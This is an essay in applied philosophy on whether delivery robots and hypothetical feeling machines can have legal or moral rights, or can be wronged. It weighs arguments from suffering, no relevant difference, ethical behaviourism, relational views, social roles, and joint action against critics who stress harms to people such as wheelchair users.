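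*Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* recounts how a European proposal to create electronic persons drew a backlash from experts, after which the final report used the phrase "a specific legal status" for sufficiently autonomous robots. Several American states have moved to rule out legal personhood for AI. Idaho barred it in 2022, along with personhood for nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. In 2024 Utah barred its courts and public bodies from recognising an AI system as a legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 proposed to declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them personhood.

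Queen Mary University of London's list of laws on the rights of machines includes the Utah ban and the delivery robot statutes of Virginia, Idaho, Ohio and other states. Idaho has both a law on delivery robots and a ban on personhood for AI, and the two are consistent if the first is about what operators may do. In a state that had both a ban and a sentence like Virginia's, Gunkel's reading would be very difficult to defend. However, a later legislature could repeal a ban, since it is only a statute.

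### From a legal right to a moral one

Even if a court agreed with Gunkel that the Virginia robot has legal rights of its own, that would not settle whether anyone can wrong it. Wright points out in *The Constitutional Rights of Advanced Robots (and of Human Beings)* that a legislature or court might confer a constitutional right because the recipient seems to deserve it or on partly pragmatic grounds. Only the first reason concerns the recipient's moral standing. Virginia's grant looks pragmatic, because drivers and police need to know what to do about a small machine on a crosswalk, and everyone already understands "treat it as a pedestrian."

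A law against damaging robots would not show that they have moral rights. Birhane and van Dijk observe in *Robot Rights?* (2020) that people can have good reasons to take care of artefacts, for instance because they took hard work to make or were a gift. None of these reasons justifies granting the artefacts rights.

A legal right can still change what people morally owe one another. Once Virginia requires cars to stop for robots at crosswalks, companies send their robots out expecting drivers to comply. A driver who hits one because it is "only a machine" wrongs the company that relied on the rule, and perhaps the customer too. Before the law existed, she might have had no duty to let the robot go first, but now she owes that duty to the people who rely on the law.

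The lack of a legal right also doesn't show that a robot has no moral claim. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* notes that women once lacked political rights that men had, but this did not show that women had no moral claim to those rights. The feeling robot would have no prospect of legal personhood in Idaho, but getting stuck in a crowd would distress it as much there as it did in Virginia, because a legislature's decision about what a robot may do in court does not determine whether the robot suffers.

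## Whether a machine can be wronged

If the demonstrator loses patience and kicks the meal robot, she owes the operator an apology and probably some money. Whether she could ever owe a robot an apology too depends on what makes something a moral patient. Philosophers disagree about that, and some of their answers would count many more machines as moral patients than others.

### The argument from feeling

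The simplest case for counting a machine as a patient goes like this:

1. Anything that can suffer has an interest in not suffering.
2. An interest of that kind can give its holder a claim against other people.
3. Some possible machine could suffer.

If all of this is true, a machine could have a claim against people, and anyone who acted against it without justification would wrong the machine.

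Hardly anyone denies that suffering is bad for whoever suffers. The meal robot needs a charged battery, but that need doesn't give it interests of its own. A flat battery is bad for the robot only in the way that rust is bad for a gate, because it makes the robot less useful to its owner. If the owner no longer wants the robot, the flat battery harms nobody.

The step from having interests to having claims on others is more controversial, because will theorists reject it for any being that cannot release others from their duties. Gunkel, in The MIT Press Reader, describes the dispute between will theory and interest theory as irresolvable. He may be right, but will theory also implies that infants have no claims, so it is a poor reason to deny claims to a robot that can feel.

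Even on the interest theory, only some interests are weighty enough to put others under a duty. A dog that hates crowds would be happier if everybody kept clear of it. Passers-by have no duty to the dog to do that, but they do have a duty to it not to kick it for fun. Similarly, the feeling robot's capacity for distress much more easily supports a claim not to be kicked than a claim that people make way for it.

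Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, consider three reasons for thinking that no machine could be enough like us, each adapted from an earlier writer: machines cannot be conscious (John Searle), they have no free will (Ada Lovelace), and they lack insight (Roger Penrose). Only the first bears directly on whether a machine could suffer. Searle imagined an English speaker in a room who receives Chinese characters, looks them up in a giant table and passes other characters out. He might seem fluent to people outside, although he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols is not enough for conscious understanding.

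Searle's argument applies to one way of building a machine. He saw no reason in principle why a machine couldn't understand Chinese, and he allowed that later research might avoid his objection. Engineers might grow something partly biological, for instance. Another objection is that consciousness needs a soul. Schwitzgebel and Garza borrow Alan Turing's reply that whatever process gives human beings souls might give one to an artificial being too. They conclude that nobody has offered a general argument against every possible artificial mind, and the argument from feeling requires only that one such mind be possible.

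This conclusion is weak, and we can't infer anything from it about the robots now on the pavement. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, writes in *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?* that today's robots "feel nothing". He adds that nobody knows what makes human beings conscious, let alone how to build a conscious robot, and concludes that robot suffering is no cause for concern any time soon. That last step seems too quick, because if we don't know what makes us conscious, we might also fail to notice when we had made something else conscious.

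Schwitzgebel and Garza worry about a hypothetical entity that says "ow!" when someone strikes its toe and professes love for its friends, while the best-informed people in the world disagree about whether it feels anything. In *The Full Rights Dilemma* (2023), Schwitzgebel considers such debatable cases a likely outcome of AI development and thinks they may arrive soon. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) describes debates on robot rights as frequently operating under "profound uncertainty" about what future machines will be capable of.

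This uncertainty should not extend to delivery robots. Experts could disagree about the entity in the example because it talks and acts as though it had feelings, but they would have very little reason to disagree about a machine that stops at an obstacle and waits.

### The argument from no relevant difference

The argument from feeling assumes that suffering is what matters. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue without that assumption, from two premises. The first is that if one entity deserves a certain degree of moral consideration and another doesn't, some relevant difference between them must explain why. The second is that some possible AIs do not differ from human beings in any relevant respect. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that some possible AIs deserve a degree of moral consideration similar to what human beings deserve. The AIs they have in mind can reason about as well as people can,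 and can feel joy and suffering.

They say that rejecting the premise about relevant differences would make ethics "implausibly arbitrary". People use the same principle to argue against racism. We can know that skin colour makes no difference to a person's moral status without first agreeing on what does, and a person who wants to treat two groups differently should be able to point to a difference that justifies it.

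Most of the dispute is about whether every possible AI would differ from us in some way that matters morally. Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that only psychological and social properties are directly relevant, so a silicon body is relevant only if it changes how its owner thinks, feels or relates to others. They support this with a thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces a small damaged part of someone's brain with an artificial part that contributes to her mind in the same way. She surely keeps her rights. If surgeons could repeat this until no natural part was left, the result would be an artificial being with the rights of a person. The argument assumes, as Schwitzgebel and Garza recognise, that her consciousness survives each operation. Someone who thinks that consciousness requires living tissue will deny that.

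Another difference is that people can copy software. If the operator has a backup of the robot, destroying the robot may seem less serious than killing an animal, though the backup would not relieve any distress the robot is in. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that one could build an AI as unique and fragile as a human being, which is all their argument requires. They grant that copying might matter in other cases. If a being splits into five virtually identical ones and one of them dies ten minutes later, that death seems less of a tragedy than the death of a being that never split.

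Schwitzgebel and Garza also object to extreme versions of the view that we owe nothing to outsiders, whether because outsiders have not joined our social contract or because our obligations weaken with distance and end at the edge of our species. They think these versions are odious because they would permit us to torture an intelligent alien. They also imagine a society in which some members have artificial brains and nobody, including those members, knows it. It would be cruel to lower a member's moral status after discovering that they had an artificial brain.

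The objection Schwitzgebel and Garza address most carefully is that an artificial being owes its existence to us. Suppose you build a human-like robot for $1,000 and maintain it for $10 a month, but after two years you decide to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead. When the robot protests, you answer that it should be grateful for the time it has had. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare this with a couple who painlessly kill their nine-year-old because they would prefer a boat, and who say they would never have had him if they had known they would be stuck with the expense. They argue that creating a being doesn't entitle the creator to end its life and, if anything, makes the creator responsible for how that life goes, as it does with parents.

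The demonstrator didn't build the feeling robot and doesn't run it, but the operator chose to send a machine that panics in crowds through the middle of a town. The operator could presumably have picked a quieter route or a calmer robot. So if the feeling robot has a complaint about getting stuck, that complaint may be mainly against the operator.

Gunkel grants the premises of the no-relevant-difference argument but objects that they could "just as easily" support the conclusion that some human beings don't deserve moral consideration. If a certain human and a certain AI are alike in every relevant respect, one can raise the AI's moral status to match the human's or lower the human's to match the AI's. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Gunkel's Criticism of the No-Relevant-Difference Argument for Robot Rights*, answers that the two inferences are not equally easy. We should reason from the more secure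 belief, and few beliefs in ethics are more secure than that at least some humans deserve substantial consideration. He admits that someone who was surer that robots are worthless than that some group of people has worth could abuse the principle, but he suspects that people who want to deny rights to others seldom reason that way. Schwitzgebel seems right about the logic, since Gunkel's version would only tempt someone who already doubted that the humans deserved consideration.

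This argument does not give the meal robot any moral status, because unlike a person, it has no feelings and nothing matters to it. Nor does it give the feeling robot the same status as a human, since the example gives that robot only a capacity to suffer. But Schwitzgebel and Garza mention a weaker version of the argument that replaces "human beings" with "mammals", and the feeling robot might well qualify under that. Anyone who thinks it wrong to torment a dog would then have to find a difference between the dog and the robot, other than what they are made of, that makes it all right to torment the robot.

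### Danaher's argument from behaviour

Neither argument provides a way to tell which machines can feel. Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, proposes to go by how they behave. If a robot is "roughly performatively equivalent" to something that people widely agree has significant moral status, meaning that it consistently behaves like that thing, then we should give the robot the same status. For example, if we owe duties to animals because they feel pain, and a robot consistently behaves as if it were in pain, we owe the robot similar duties. Danaher argues that robots can meet this standard, so it can be right to give a robot significant moral status.

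Danaher calls this view *ethical behaviourism*. He accepts that inner states such as pain are more than the behaviour that expresses them, and that consciousness may be what ultimately gives a being its moral status. But we cannot observe anyone else's experiences directly, so we have to infer them from behaviour, and he argues that evidence good enough for a dog or a stranger ought to be good enough for a robot. He applies this even to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that act exactly like people but have no experiences. He thinks we should treat a zombie as we would treat anyone else, because we could never know that it was one.

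Danaher defends the premise about equivalence against several objections. One is that a robot is made of the wrong stuff. He asks readers to imagine learning from a medical test that their spouse of twenty years is an alien with a silicon-based biology. The spouse is as loving as ever, and he thinks it would be remarkably cruel to withdraw all moral concern because of the test. Another objection is that a robot's pain behaviour is fake. Danaher compares the robot to a friend who limps into your office complaining of a sore leg. If you see the friend sprinting down the street the next day, you have reason to think he was lying, but your evidence is still his behaviour. If he limps everywhere and complains to everyone, you have no grounds for calling him a fraud.

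The philosopher Michael Hauskeller raises a third objection, arguing that as long as we can explain a robot's behaviour by saying that someone programmed it to behave that way, we have no good reason to think that the behaviour expresses anything. Danaher replies that parents may one day design their children through genetic engineering, and that those children would have the same moral status as any others.

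Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, thinks this reply misses the point, and he has a good case. Hauskeller needn't claim that nothing designed could ever have moral status. When a real dog yelps and runs away after somebody kicks it, pain is by far the best explanation we have. If a robot dog does the same, either it feels pain or engineers built it to act as if it did. The second explanation is much more plausible, because nobody knows how to build a robot that feels pain, and doing so would complicate the design without making the dog any more convincing. The behaviour is therefore poor evidence of pain in the robot, even though it is good evidence in a real dog.

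Smids adds that we also know the robot dog has no nerves or central nervous system, whereas a real dog has a brain that shares an evolutionary history with ours. He treats biology as evidence of the capacity to feel, not as a requirement for it. This evidence could sometimes count in a machine's favour, as with a robot that Kevin Warwick connected to a network of living rat neurons. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2024) similarly argue in *Against Organic/Artificial Parity in Consciousness Attributions* that organic beings, even extraterrestrial ones, are more likely to be conscious than artificial ones, all else being equal. But they also think that an artificial being is conscious if it has whatever consciousness depends on.

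Danaher could reply that the absence of a nervous system is more behavioural evidence, since he defines behaviour broadly enough to include observable activity in the brain. But if looking inside the machine counts as observing its behaviour, it is hard to see what his claim that what goes on "on the inside" doesn't matter still rules out.

Deciding which behaviour to compare is also a problem. Smids imagines a robot that looks for food like a hamster, roars like a lion when someone hits it and wags its tail like a dog. It doesn't behave like any known animal, yet if the robot dog feels pain, this robot might too. Anyone who explains why the roar is relevant and the tail-wagging isn't must already have decided that pain is what matters, and Danaher hoped to avoid taking sides on that question.

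Danaher thinks the threshold robots must reach may be quite low, and that some may have crossed it already. The meal robot probably hasn't. It steers round people and stops at kerbs, but that kind of behaviour is not why people think we owe things to animals.

An operator could change that fairly cheaply. Suppose it made the meal robot whimper whenever somebody blocked its path. This wouldn't convince Danaher for long, because the robot would carry on as if nothing had happened once the sound stopped. The operator might then program it to tremble for a while, avoid the spot the next day and keep away from anyone who had blocked it before. At some point Danaher would have to say that people owed the robot something, even if the operator had added these behaviours only to clear the pavement. Smids can reply that we know the robot whimpers because it was programmed to. This seems the better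 answer, since otherwise an operator could create duties to its robot just by programming it to look upset.

For such cases, Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that designers build machines that tend to provoke the emotional reactions their moral status warrants. To illustrate the danger of a mismatch, they imagine that ASIMO, a small humanoid robot made by Honda, falls overboard along with a human stranger. ASIMO pleads so convincingly for help that a passenger saves it while the stranger drowns. They also propose that we avoid creating machines whose moral status is unclear.

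The opposite error is possible with the feeling robot, which might be a plain white box on wheels that stops when it gets stuck and gives no sign of its distress. Danaher thinks the right behaviour is enough for moral status but isn't necessary for it, so the lack of such behaviour wouldn't prove that the robot had no moral status. But he is sceptical of any theory on which a being could be sentient without showing it, and his method would give the demonstrator no reason to suspect that it could feel. An engineer who knew how the robot worked might have such a reason, which is another argument for taking all the evidence into account.

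### The relational view

Gunkel and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh think moral status arises from how we meet others and live with them, and that it is a mistake to start by asking what is inside the robot. According to *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022), Coeckelbergh seems to have been the first to use the term "social-relational," in a 2010 paper, although Gunkel had begun writing about the moral consideration of robots a few years earlier.

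Like Danaher, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel start from the difficulty that we cannot observe other minds directly and that philosophers have never agreed on which inner property matters. They argue that people respond to a baby or a pet as someone who counts before they have a theory of why it does. Danaher treats outward behaviour as evidence of an inner fact that settles the matter, whereas Coeckelbergh and Gunkel think there may be no such fact and that we decide together who belongs to the moral community. Their view is separate from the argument that a robot might acquire rights from a role it plays in a community. *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?* examines this relational view alongside Danaher's ethical behaviourism. On either view, robots could have moral status without anyone first proving that they have minds.

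The fact that people respond before they theorise does not show that their response creates moral status. People have often responded to other human beings with contempt, and that did not make those human beings any less able to be wronged. Schwitzgebel and Garza allow that social relationships may matter to moral status, and even that other people's opinions might, but they call the second possibility worrying. A defender of the relational view could answer that it concerns how we ought to respond, so those who responded with contempt were wrong to do so. But then something other than their response must have made it wrong, and the obvious candidate is that their victims could suffer.

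Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that the relational view is still human-centred, because it makes a robot's standing depend on how people relate to it. Its supporters present it as a way to get beyond a human-centred ethics. He also thinks that the robot's properties still matter indirectly, since they shape how people relate to it. This second point fits what Schwitzgebel and Garza report from developmental psychology. From infancy, people more readily attribute mental states to things that have eyes, seem to move towards goals and react to what others do. A relational view based on people's actual responses would therefore tend to favour robots with faces.

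Oddly, the view implies that the meal robot's status could change from one street to the next. It might have some standing in a suburb where children wave at it and none outside a political office where a crowd regards it as a nuisance. If nobody ever warmed to the feeling robot, perhaps because of how it looked, it is unclear how someone who holds the view could explain what was wrong with kicking it. They might say that the kicker ought to have been more open to it. Gunkel, at least, doesn't claim that the view settles such cases. He writes in The MIT Press Reader that he "honestly can't answer" whether robots can or should have rights.

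### The denial that machines are candidates at all

*Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale, 2024) argues that the question of whether a machine can be wronged should not arise, because machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. This is a stronger position than saying that today's robots have no rights. On this view, complaining that someone has deprived a robot of its rights is as confused as proposing to grant it rights.

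They draw on phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as people live it, and on approaches in cognitive science that reject Descartes's separation of mind and body. An earlier conference abstract, *Debunking Robot Rights*, summarises the view that machines are not beings of our kind but elements within our way of being that shape what people do. On this account, a delivery robot is part of how people get their dinner, as the kerb and the doorbell are. By contrast, a person who believes that human beings are physical machines may see no reason to withhold rights from other intelligent machines.

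This describes the meal robot very well, and everyone in the debate can accept that. They disagree about whether it describes every possible machine. Schwitzgebel and Garza's argument requires only one exception, and they would ask which operation turned the patient with artificial brain parts from a being into an element in other people's lives. Birhane and her co-authors could reject the example because a mind is not a set of parts that a surgeon could swap one by one. They could also reject the idea of a feeling robot as incoherent. But if they grant that the robot suffers, calling it a machine does not seem enough to show that kicking it wrongs no one. If they define a machine as something without a life of its own, the feeling robot is not a machine by their definition, and the demonstrator still has to decide how to treat it.

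Birhane and colleagues also make ethical and legal arguments, building on the case two of them made in *Robot Rights?*. We Robot's *Abeba Birhane* (2021), the announcement of a conference version, summarises these arguments. They argue that because machines already harm or could harm the most marginalised people in society, the debate on AI ethics should be about limits on machines, not rights for them. They also argue that the best legal analogy to robot rights is the rights of corporations, not human rights, and warn that claims about robot rights could shield the companies behind today's AI from legal accountability.

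*The Algorithmic Blind Spot* extends the ethical worry to how the field divides its attention. It argues that when debates about the status of speculative future machines become as prominent as research on harms people suffer now, those harms seem less urgent and attract less regulation. It describes this as a pattern in the field's discourse and does not accuse individual scholars.

Gunkel has heard similar complaints for years. He quotes critics who called the idea of robot rights "a bit of a fairy tale" and the debate "distracting and irresponsible", and he responds that how we think about the question will have lasting consequences for us as well as for others. He adds that giving a robot one right need not mean giving it every human right. Neither reply removes the worry that the debate is a distraction, and a city council with an afternoon to discuss delivery robots would probably do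 better to discuss the wheelchair users who cannot get past them. But those priorities don't affect whether anyone could wrong a robot that feels, just as the existence of hungry children doesn't show that animals feel no pain.

The legal worry is a stronger objection to current delivery robot law, because today's robots belong to companies and have no interests of their own. Giving the meal robot a right would in practice give its operator another one. The feeling robot's interests can conflict with the company's, for example if the company wants to keep sending it into crowds. A claim the robot held against its operator would then limit the company instead of protecting it.

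### Duties about robots that are not owed to robots

Many people who are sure that robots feel nothing still wince when someone kicks one. Sparrow discusses a woman in Brisbane who saw a dog-shaped robot called Stampy trotting towards her and kicked it hard in the head. He thinks that if she did something wrong, it cannot be because she hurt the robot. The usual objection to damaging somebody else's property applies to the robot just as it would to a bicycle, but it doesn't explain why it is disturbing to watch a person abuse a robot he owns.

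People now extend to robots an argument that Kant made about animals. He denied that animals were worthy of moral concern in themselves, but thought that people who abused them would develop cruel habits and go on to treat other people badly. He concluded that we have a duty not to torment animals, which philosophers call an *indirect duty* because it is owed to other people. Kate Darling has argued along related lines that the law might protect social robots, the sort that people get attached to, somewhat as it protects animals from cruelty.

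Whether abusing a robot makes people crueller is an empirical question, and Sparrow considers the evidence unpromising. He compares the idea to the claim about violent video games, which researchers still dispute. Most people can tell fantasy from reality. He grants that the idea has some appeal, since advertising relies on associations to change how people behave.

Sparrow argues that the way a person treats a robot can be wrong because of the attitude it expresses to whatever the robot represents, regardless of what the person does later. Someone who is kind to "male" robots and nasty to "female" ones is behaving in a sexist way, even if he never mistreats a woman. If you found your ex gleefully taking a baseball bat to a robot made in your image, you would learn something about how your ex felt about you. Sparrow follows Aristotle in asking what sort of person would do such things.

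None of this gives the robot a claim. In the baseball bat example, you are the one who could reasonably complain. On Kant's account, the people with a stake are those the kicker might hurt later. If the last person alive kicked the last robot, there would be no operator to compensate and nobody left for her to be cruel to, so Kant's reason for not kicking the meal robot would no longer apply. Sparrow could still say that the kick reflects badly on her, but a person can behave badly without wronging anybody. If she kicked the feeling robot instead, the kick would hurt it as much as it would in a crowded street.

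Indirect duties also do little for a robot trying to get past a demonstration. Standing still in front of a machine is not cruel, and it's hard to believe that it would make anyone cruel. It usually expresses a view about the political office, or perhaps about the company. Sparrow thinks that some hostility towards robots in shared spaces may be a sign of a healthy democracy, because governments increasingly use them to spy on people and police them. He suggests that asking what our actions reveal about us might be a reason to give police and military robots "the boot". On his account, whether it is wrong to kick a robot can depend on what the robot stands for. If the robot could feel the kick, that would be a reason not to kick it, whichever side it worked for.

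## Whether a social role can give a machine rights

Today's delivery robots feel nothing, so the argument from feeling gives them no rights. Daniel Estrada, who teaches at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, thinks some simple robots deserve rights anyway because of the jobs they do among people. This differs from the relational view, which starts from how people respond to a robot.

### Estrada's argument

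In steps, it goes like this:

1. Some robots already take part in social life. Delivery robots, for example, do a job on pavements full of people.
2. Anything that takes part in social life in this way deserves the protection its role requires, whether or not it can feel.
3. It is unfair to judge a machine by a stricter standard than we apply to a person doing the same task.
4. People may use the pavement to make deliveries.
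5. So a city that bans delivery robots from its pavements may infringe the robots' rights.

In 2017 San Francisco restricted delivery robots on its sidewalks, citing safety and the priority of pedestrians. Estrada's *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* uses this case to ask how far a ban might infringe the robots' right to use public space. Estrada adds that crowds often bully robots in public places, and that robots seem to need protection from this whether or not they are persons.

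Machines seem to take part in social life, but it is less clear how much of this they do themselves. Estrada (2020), in *Human supremacy as posthuman risk*, mentions Lil Miquela, an artificial "influencer" with millions of followers, and programs that write poetry. The same paper describes Kiwibots, a company whose delivery robots in the San Francisco Bay Area relied on operators in Colombia earning less than $2 an hour. Birhane and van Dijk argue in *Robot Rights?* that supposedly autonomous systems depend on so much human labour that it is hard to draw a boundary around the thing that would get the rights. If a worker in Colombia steers the robot round a pushchair, then arguably she, rather than the robot, is taking part in street life.

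The step from having a role to deserving protection is more doubtful. Traffic lights also have a role in public life. They respond to approaching cars, everyone relies on them, and people who smash them break the law. But the law protects them for the sake of people who want to cross the road safely, not for their own sake. A delivery robot moves around and does more, so talking about its goals is more natural, but it still has no stake in reaching them.

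Estrada thinks comparing service robots with service animals doesn't help fill this gap. Animals can suffer, but he finds it implausible that service robots could suffer in a morally important way. Service animals also help disabled people get into places they otherwise couldn't, whereas tech companies use robots to serve their customers. His argument therefore relies mainly on fairness.

### Fair play for machines

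Estrada takes the phrase "fair play" from a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, in which Alan Turing answered an objection to the idea of an intelligent machine. For certain logical systems, no machine can separate all the provable formulae from the unprovable ones, so a machine built to do this must sometimes fail to answer. The objection holds that a mathematician with the same problem would look for new methods and eventually reach a decision. Turing replied that engineers could let the machine give an occasional wrong answer instead. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, and we give them another chance, but "the machine would probably be allowed no mercy".

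Estrada reads this as a complaint about a double standard, and points out that one can make it without believing that the machine thinks. On his reading, a machine passes a fair version of Turing's test if it meets the standards by which we judge people at the same task. A delivery robot would have to bring the right dinner to the right address without hurting anybody. It would not have to resemble a person, and Estrada calls a comparison with human abilities "at best mismatched".

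Turing also said that a machine must have contact with human beings to adapt to their standards. That gives a city some reason to allow trials, since a robot that never encounters pedestrians is unlikely to get better at moving among them. But the pedestrians and the operator are the ones who would benefit.

A double standard can be unfair without being unfair to the thing judged. If the judge at a village show marks one gardener's marrows more strictly than everyone else's, he wrongs the gardener, not the marrows. Similarly, if a city kept robots off the pavement because of a hazard that human couriers with trolleys caused just as often, their operator could complain of arbitrary treatment. Fairness alone doesn't show that the robots could complain too; that would need a further argument.

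Estrada also weakens his case against bans by conceding that we might expect driverless vehicles to meet stricter safety standards than human drivers, and that such a departure from fair play isn't necessarily unethical or in need of correction. A ban may therefore be acceptable even if it applies a double standard. The city would owe the operator a reason, and it could often give one, such as that people easily trip over a low machine that stops without warning.

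### Robots as legal agents

Estrada derives the rights that come with a robot's role from his proposal that the law treat robots as agents authorized to act for a principal. Such an agent need not be a moral agent. The idea comes from Chopra and White's 2011 book, *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*. The agent has a duty to act in the principal's interest, and its right to operate depends on how faithfully it can represent the principal and on what the role involves. The meal robot's principal would be its operator.

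The model explains quite well how a machine can do business for a company. When a shop assistant sells you a kettle, the contract is between you and the shop, so you don't sue the assistant if the kettle doesn't work. Likewise, if a robot sold you a dinner at the kerb, its operator would be bound to provide the dinner and entitled to the money. The robot would exercise only a claim derived from the operator's. *Rights For Autonomous Artificial Agents?* supports this reading, presenting legal agency for programs mainly as a way to protect the people who use or deal with them.

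Estrada observes that lawyers and accountants remain persons while they act for others. This shows that an agent can have rights of its own, but not that acting as an agent creates them. A lawyer has a right not to be assaulted on her way to court, but she has it as a person and would keep it if she lost all her clients.

The law of agency also ordinarily requires both the agent and the principal to be persons. A legislature could make the robot a legal person, but then agency would not be the alternative to personhood that Estrada wants. It could instead create a special kind of agent without legal personhood, but then the robot's claims against passers-by would still belong to the operator.

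Estrada hopes for more than this. He acknowledges that agency law grew out of slavery and indentured servitude, and worries that rights based on social roles might look like a "3/5th compromise for robots", a reference to the rule in the original US Constitution that counted an enslaved person as three-fifths of a free one. He replies that being a principal is also a role. A robot could first be the principal for other robots, as a sort of manager, and eventually for itself.

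A robot that was its own principal would have more than a derived claim. But a robot that manages ten meal robots still works for the operator, and promoting it again wouldn't change that. To act for itself, it would need purposes that count as its own, and the argument from social roles was supposed to work whether or not a robot has such purposes. A robot that acted for itself would also be unusual in law. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's point that for two thousand years nonhuman legal persons, from Roman corporations to Hindu idols, have acted through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace.

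One of Estrada's examples fits the derived reading better than the ambitious one. Human rights activists in Mexico used automated Twitter accounts to get round state censorship, and he comments that in such conditions "silencing bots is silencing people". That seems right, and it explains why the censorship was wrong, since the state was trying to stop the activists from speaking. He also cites a guideline among bot makers that a bot is "an extension of its creator's will". If a delivery robot is an extension of its operator's will, whoever blocks it is dealing with the operator.

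### Löhr on acting together

*Robot rights in joint action* (Löhr, 2022) defends a more modest kind of right. People who do something together owe each other things that they don't owe to strangers. In one example, Arnold and Anita are hiking in the mountains when Arnold gets tired and walks off without a word. Anita was entitled to be told, and when they next meet she is entitled to an explanation or an apology. If they are cooking soup and she adds too much salt, she owes him an explanation or an apology. They owe each other these duties because of what they are doing together, and neither needs a court to enforce them because a complaint is usually enough.

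Löhr then supposes that Anita is a robot with no consciousness. She can still tell Arnold that he has bought the wrong wood for the house they are building, decide whether his excuse is any good and refuse to continue if he keeps buying the wrong wood. Complaints and apologies then serve the same purpose as they do between two people, which is to make clear the terms on which each will cooperate. Löhr assumes that the correct use of words like "entitled" depends mainly on their function in conversation. He doesn't argue for this assumption and claims only that it is not implausible. If it is true, the robot really has entitlements against Arnold.

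The argument depends heavily on this assumption. A phone that locks after several wrong passcodes also stops cooperating until its user meets certain conditions, but nobody owes the phone an apology. Löhr can reply that he requires a machine to tell good excuses from bad ones, which the phone can't do. But suppose the owner of a household robot has programmed it to stop making sandwiches for anyone who pushes it, and to start again after an apology that it judges sincere. A person who pushes the robot has broken the owner's rules, but it isn't obvious that he has also wronged the robot.

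Löhr argues that these entitlements cannot belong only to the owner. If Arnold asks the robot why the soup is so salty, it might answer that it plans to add water later, whereas the company could only refer him to an engineer. This shows that the robot is the better source of an explanation. But a navigation app can also explain a detour better than its manufacturer can, and we don't owe the app anything as a result.

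Even if Löhr is right, the rights he defends are limited. They don't include a right to vote or not to be harmed, and the owner may still turn the robot off and must pay for what it breaks. He also restricts them to "cooperobs", robots that can assess criticism and refuse to cooperate, unlike factory arms and the vehicles he expects to fill our streets. If Arnold abandoned a simpler robot on the mountain, he would owe the explanation to the company that lent it to him. The meal robot is one of these simpler robots, so it has no rights under the theory.

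### Strangers and crowds

Suppose, though, that the operator replaces the meal robot with a cooperob, and it meets a stranger coming the other way on a pavement. They adjust to each other, one going left and the other right, which looks a little like acting together. But they are on separate errands and just happen to be using the same pavement. If the stranger stops at a shop window or turns back, she doesn't owe the robot the notice that Arnold owed Anita. She wouldn't owe it to a human stranger either.

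Löhr counts even a game of tennis with a robot as a weak form of cooperation, so he might say that people passing each other share the goal of not colliding. That goal would entitle them not to be misled. If a robot can ever have grounds for complaint, it has them when a stranger waves it forward and then steps in front of it. But the shared goal doesn't settle who should give way, because they avoid a collision whichever of them does.

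The demonstrators outside the political office have even less to do with the robot. They haven't started a joint project with it, and it can't commit them to one by announcing it. The household robot can get people to behave by refusing to make their sandwiches, but the demonstrators don't want anything from a delivery robot, so its refusal to cooperate would have little effect on them.

The demonstrators are acting together, so if a steward goes home without telling anyone, the rest can fairly complain. On Löhr's view, they might also owe something to a robot that had joined in, for instance by carrying their water, if they then left it behind. But this doesn't apply to a robot making a delivery to someone else, because it hasn't joined in.

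In the medical robot example, the patient's need gives people a reason to move whether or not they have agreed to cooperate. Once they begin to help, joint action could give them a further reason to continue. If a demonstrator offers to keep a path clear and then wanders off, she lets down the other helpers as well as the patient.

### The wheelchair user's objection

Birhane and van Dijk think that asking about the robot's right to the pavement puts the wrong concern first. *Robot Rights?* describes a wheelchair user who could not get onto the pavement because a delivery robot was blocking the ramp. They write that asking in such a case whether robots have a right to public space, or whether a ban might infringe it, is "like protecting the gun instead of the victim". In their view, a company is using a machine to monopolise public space for profit, which stops a person from moving freely.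 Ramps let wheelchair users get around a city on their own, and a robot that blocks one takes away some of that independence.

This is a decisive objection to any defence of the robot's access that considers only the robot and its job. The wheelchair user's claim to the ramp is much stronger than a company's claim to use it for delivering a dinner. If a ban were the only way to keep ramps clear, it would be justified even if the operator had a pro tanto right to use the pavement. The objection also shows how the phrase "robot rights" can mislead by making a commercial interest sound like the claim of a vulnerable minority. Birhane and colleagues consider this a serious danger because they think the main effect of corporate rights has been to undermine the rights of workers, consumers and voters.

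Estrada denies that concern for machines has to come at the expense of people. His example is a group of programmers who campaigned under the hashtag #botALLY when Twitter's new rules threatened to remove their bots. One of them, Darius Kazemi, had a bot that made jokes by combining headlines, and some of the jokes seemed to insult transgender people. He added a filter after others pointed this out. Estrada thinks that identifying with their bots made these programmers take more responsibility for them. He may be right that sympathy isn't in fixed supply, but a ramp has limited space, and the wheelchair user has to stay in the road while the robot is standing on it.

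The objection about the blocked ramp doesn't show that robots have no rights. Birhane and van Dijk do argue that machines cannot have rights at all, but they base this on their view of what human beings are, and they say they are questioning the debate's assumptions rather than the validity of its reasoning. Once the ramps are clear, a city still has to decide whether robots may use the rest of the pavement. People who find it hard to leave home might reasonably object to a total ban, and the operator might reasonably say that a rule about ramps would have been enough, but these complaints would belong to them and not to the robot.

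Fair play supports Birhane and van Dijk about the ramp. If a human courier had parked her trolley there, the wheelchair user could have told her to move it.

### The human-courier test

Any right claimed for a robot because of its job can be tested in the same way, by asking what a person doing that job could demand. If the claim rests on equal treatment, the robot can't have a greater right than that person. A courier's pedestrian rights don't let her demand that a demonstration part for her, so equal treatment doesn't give that right to a robot doing her job.

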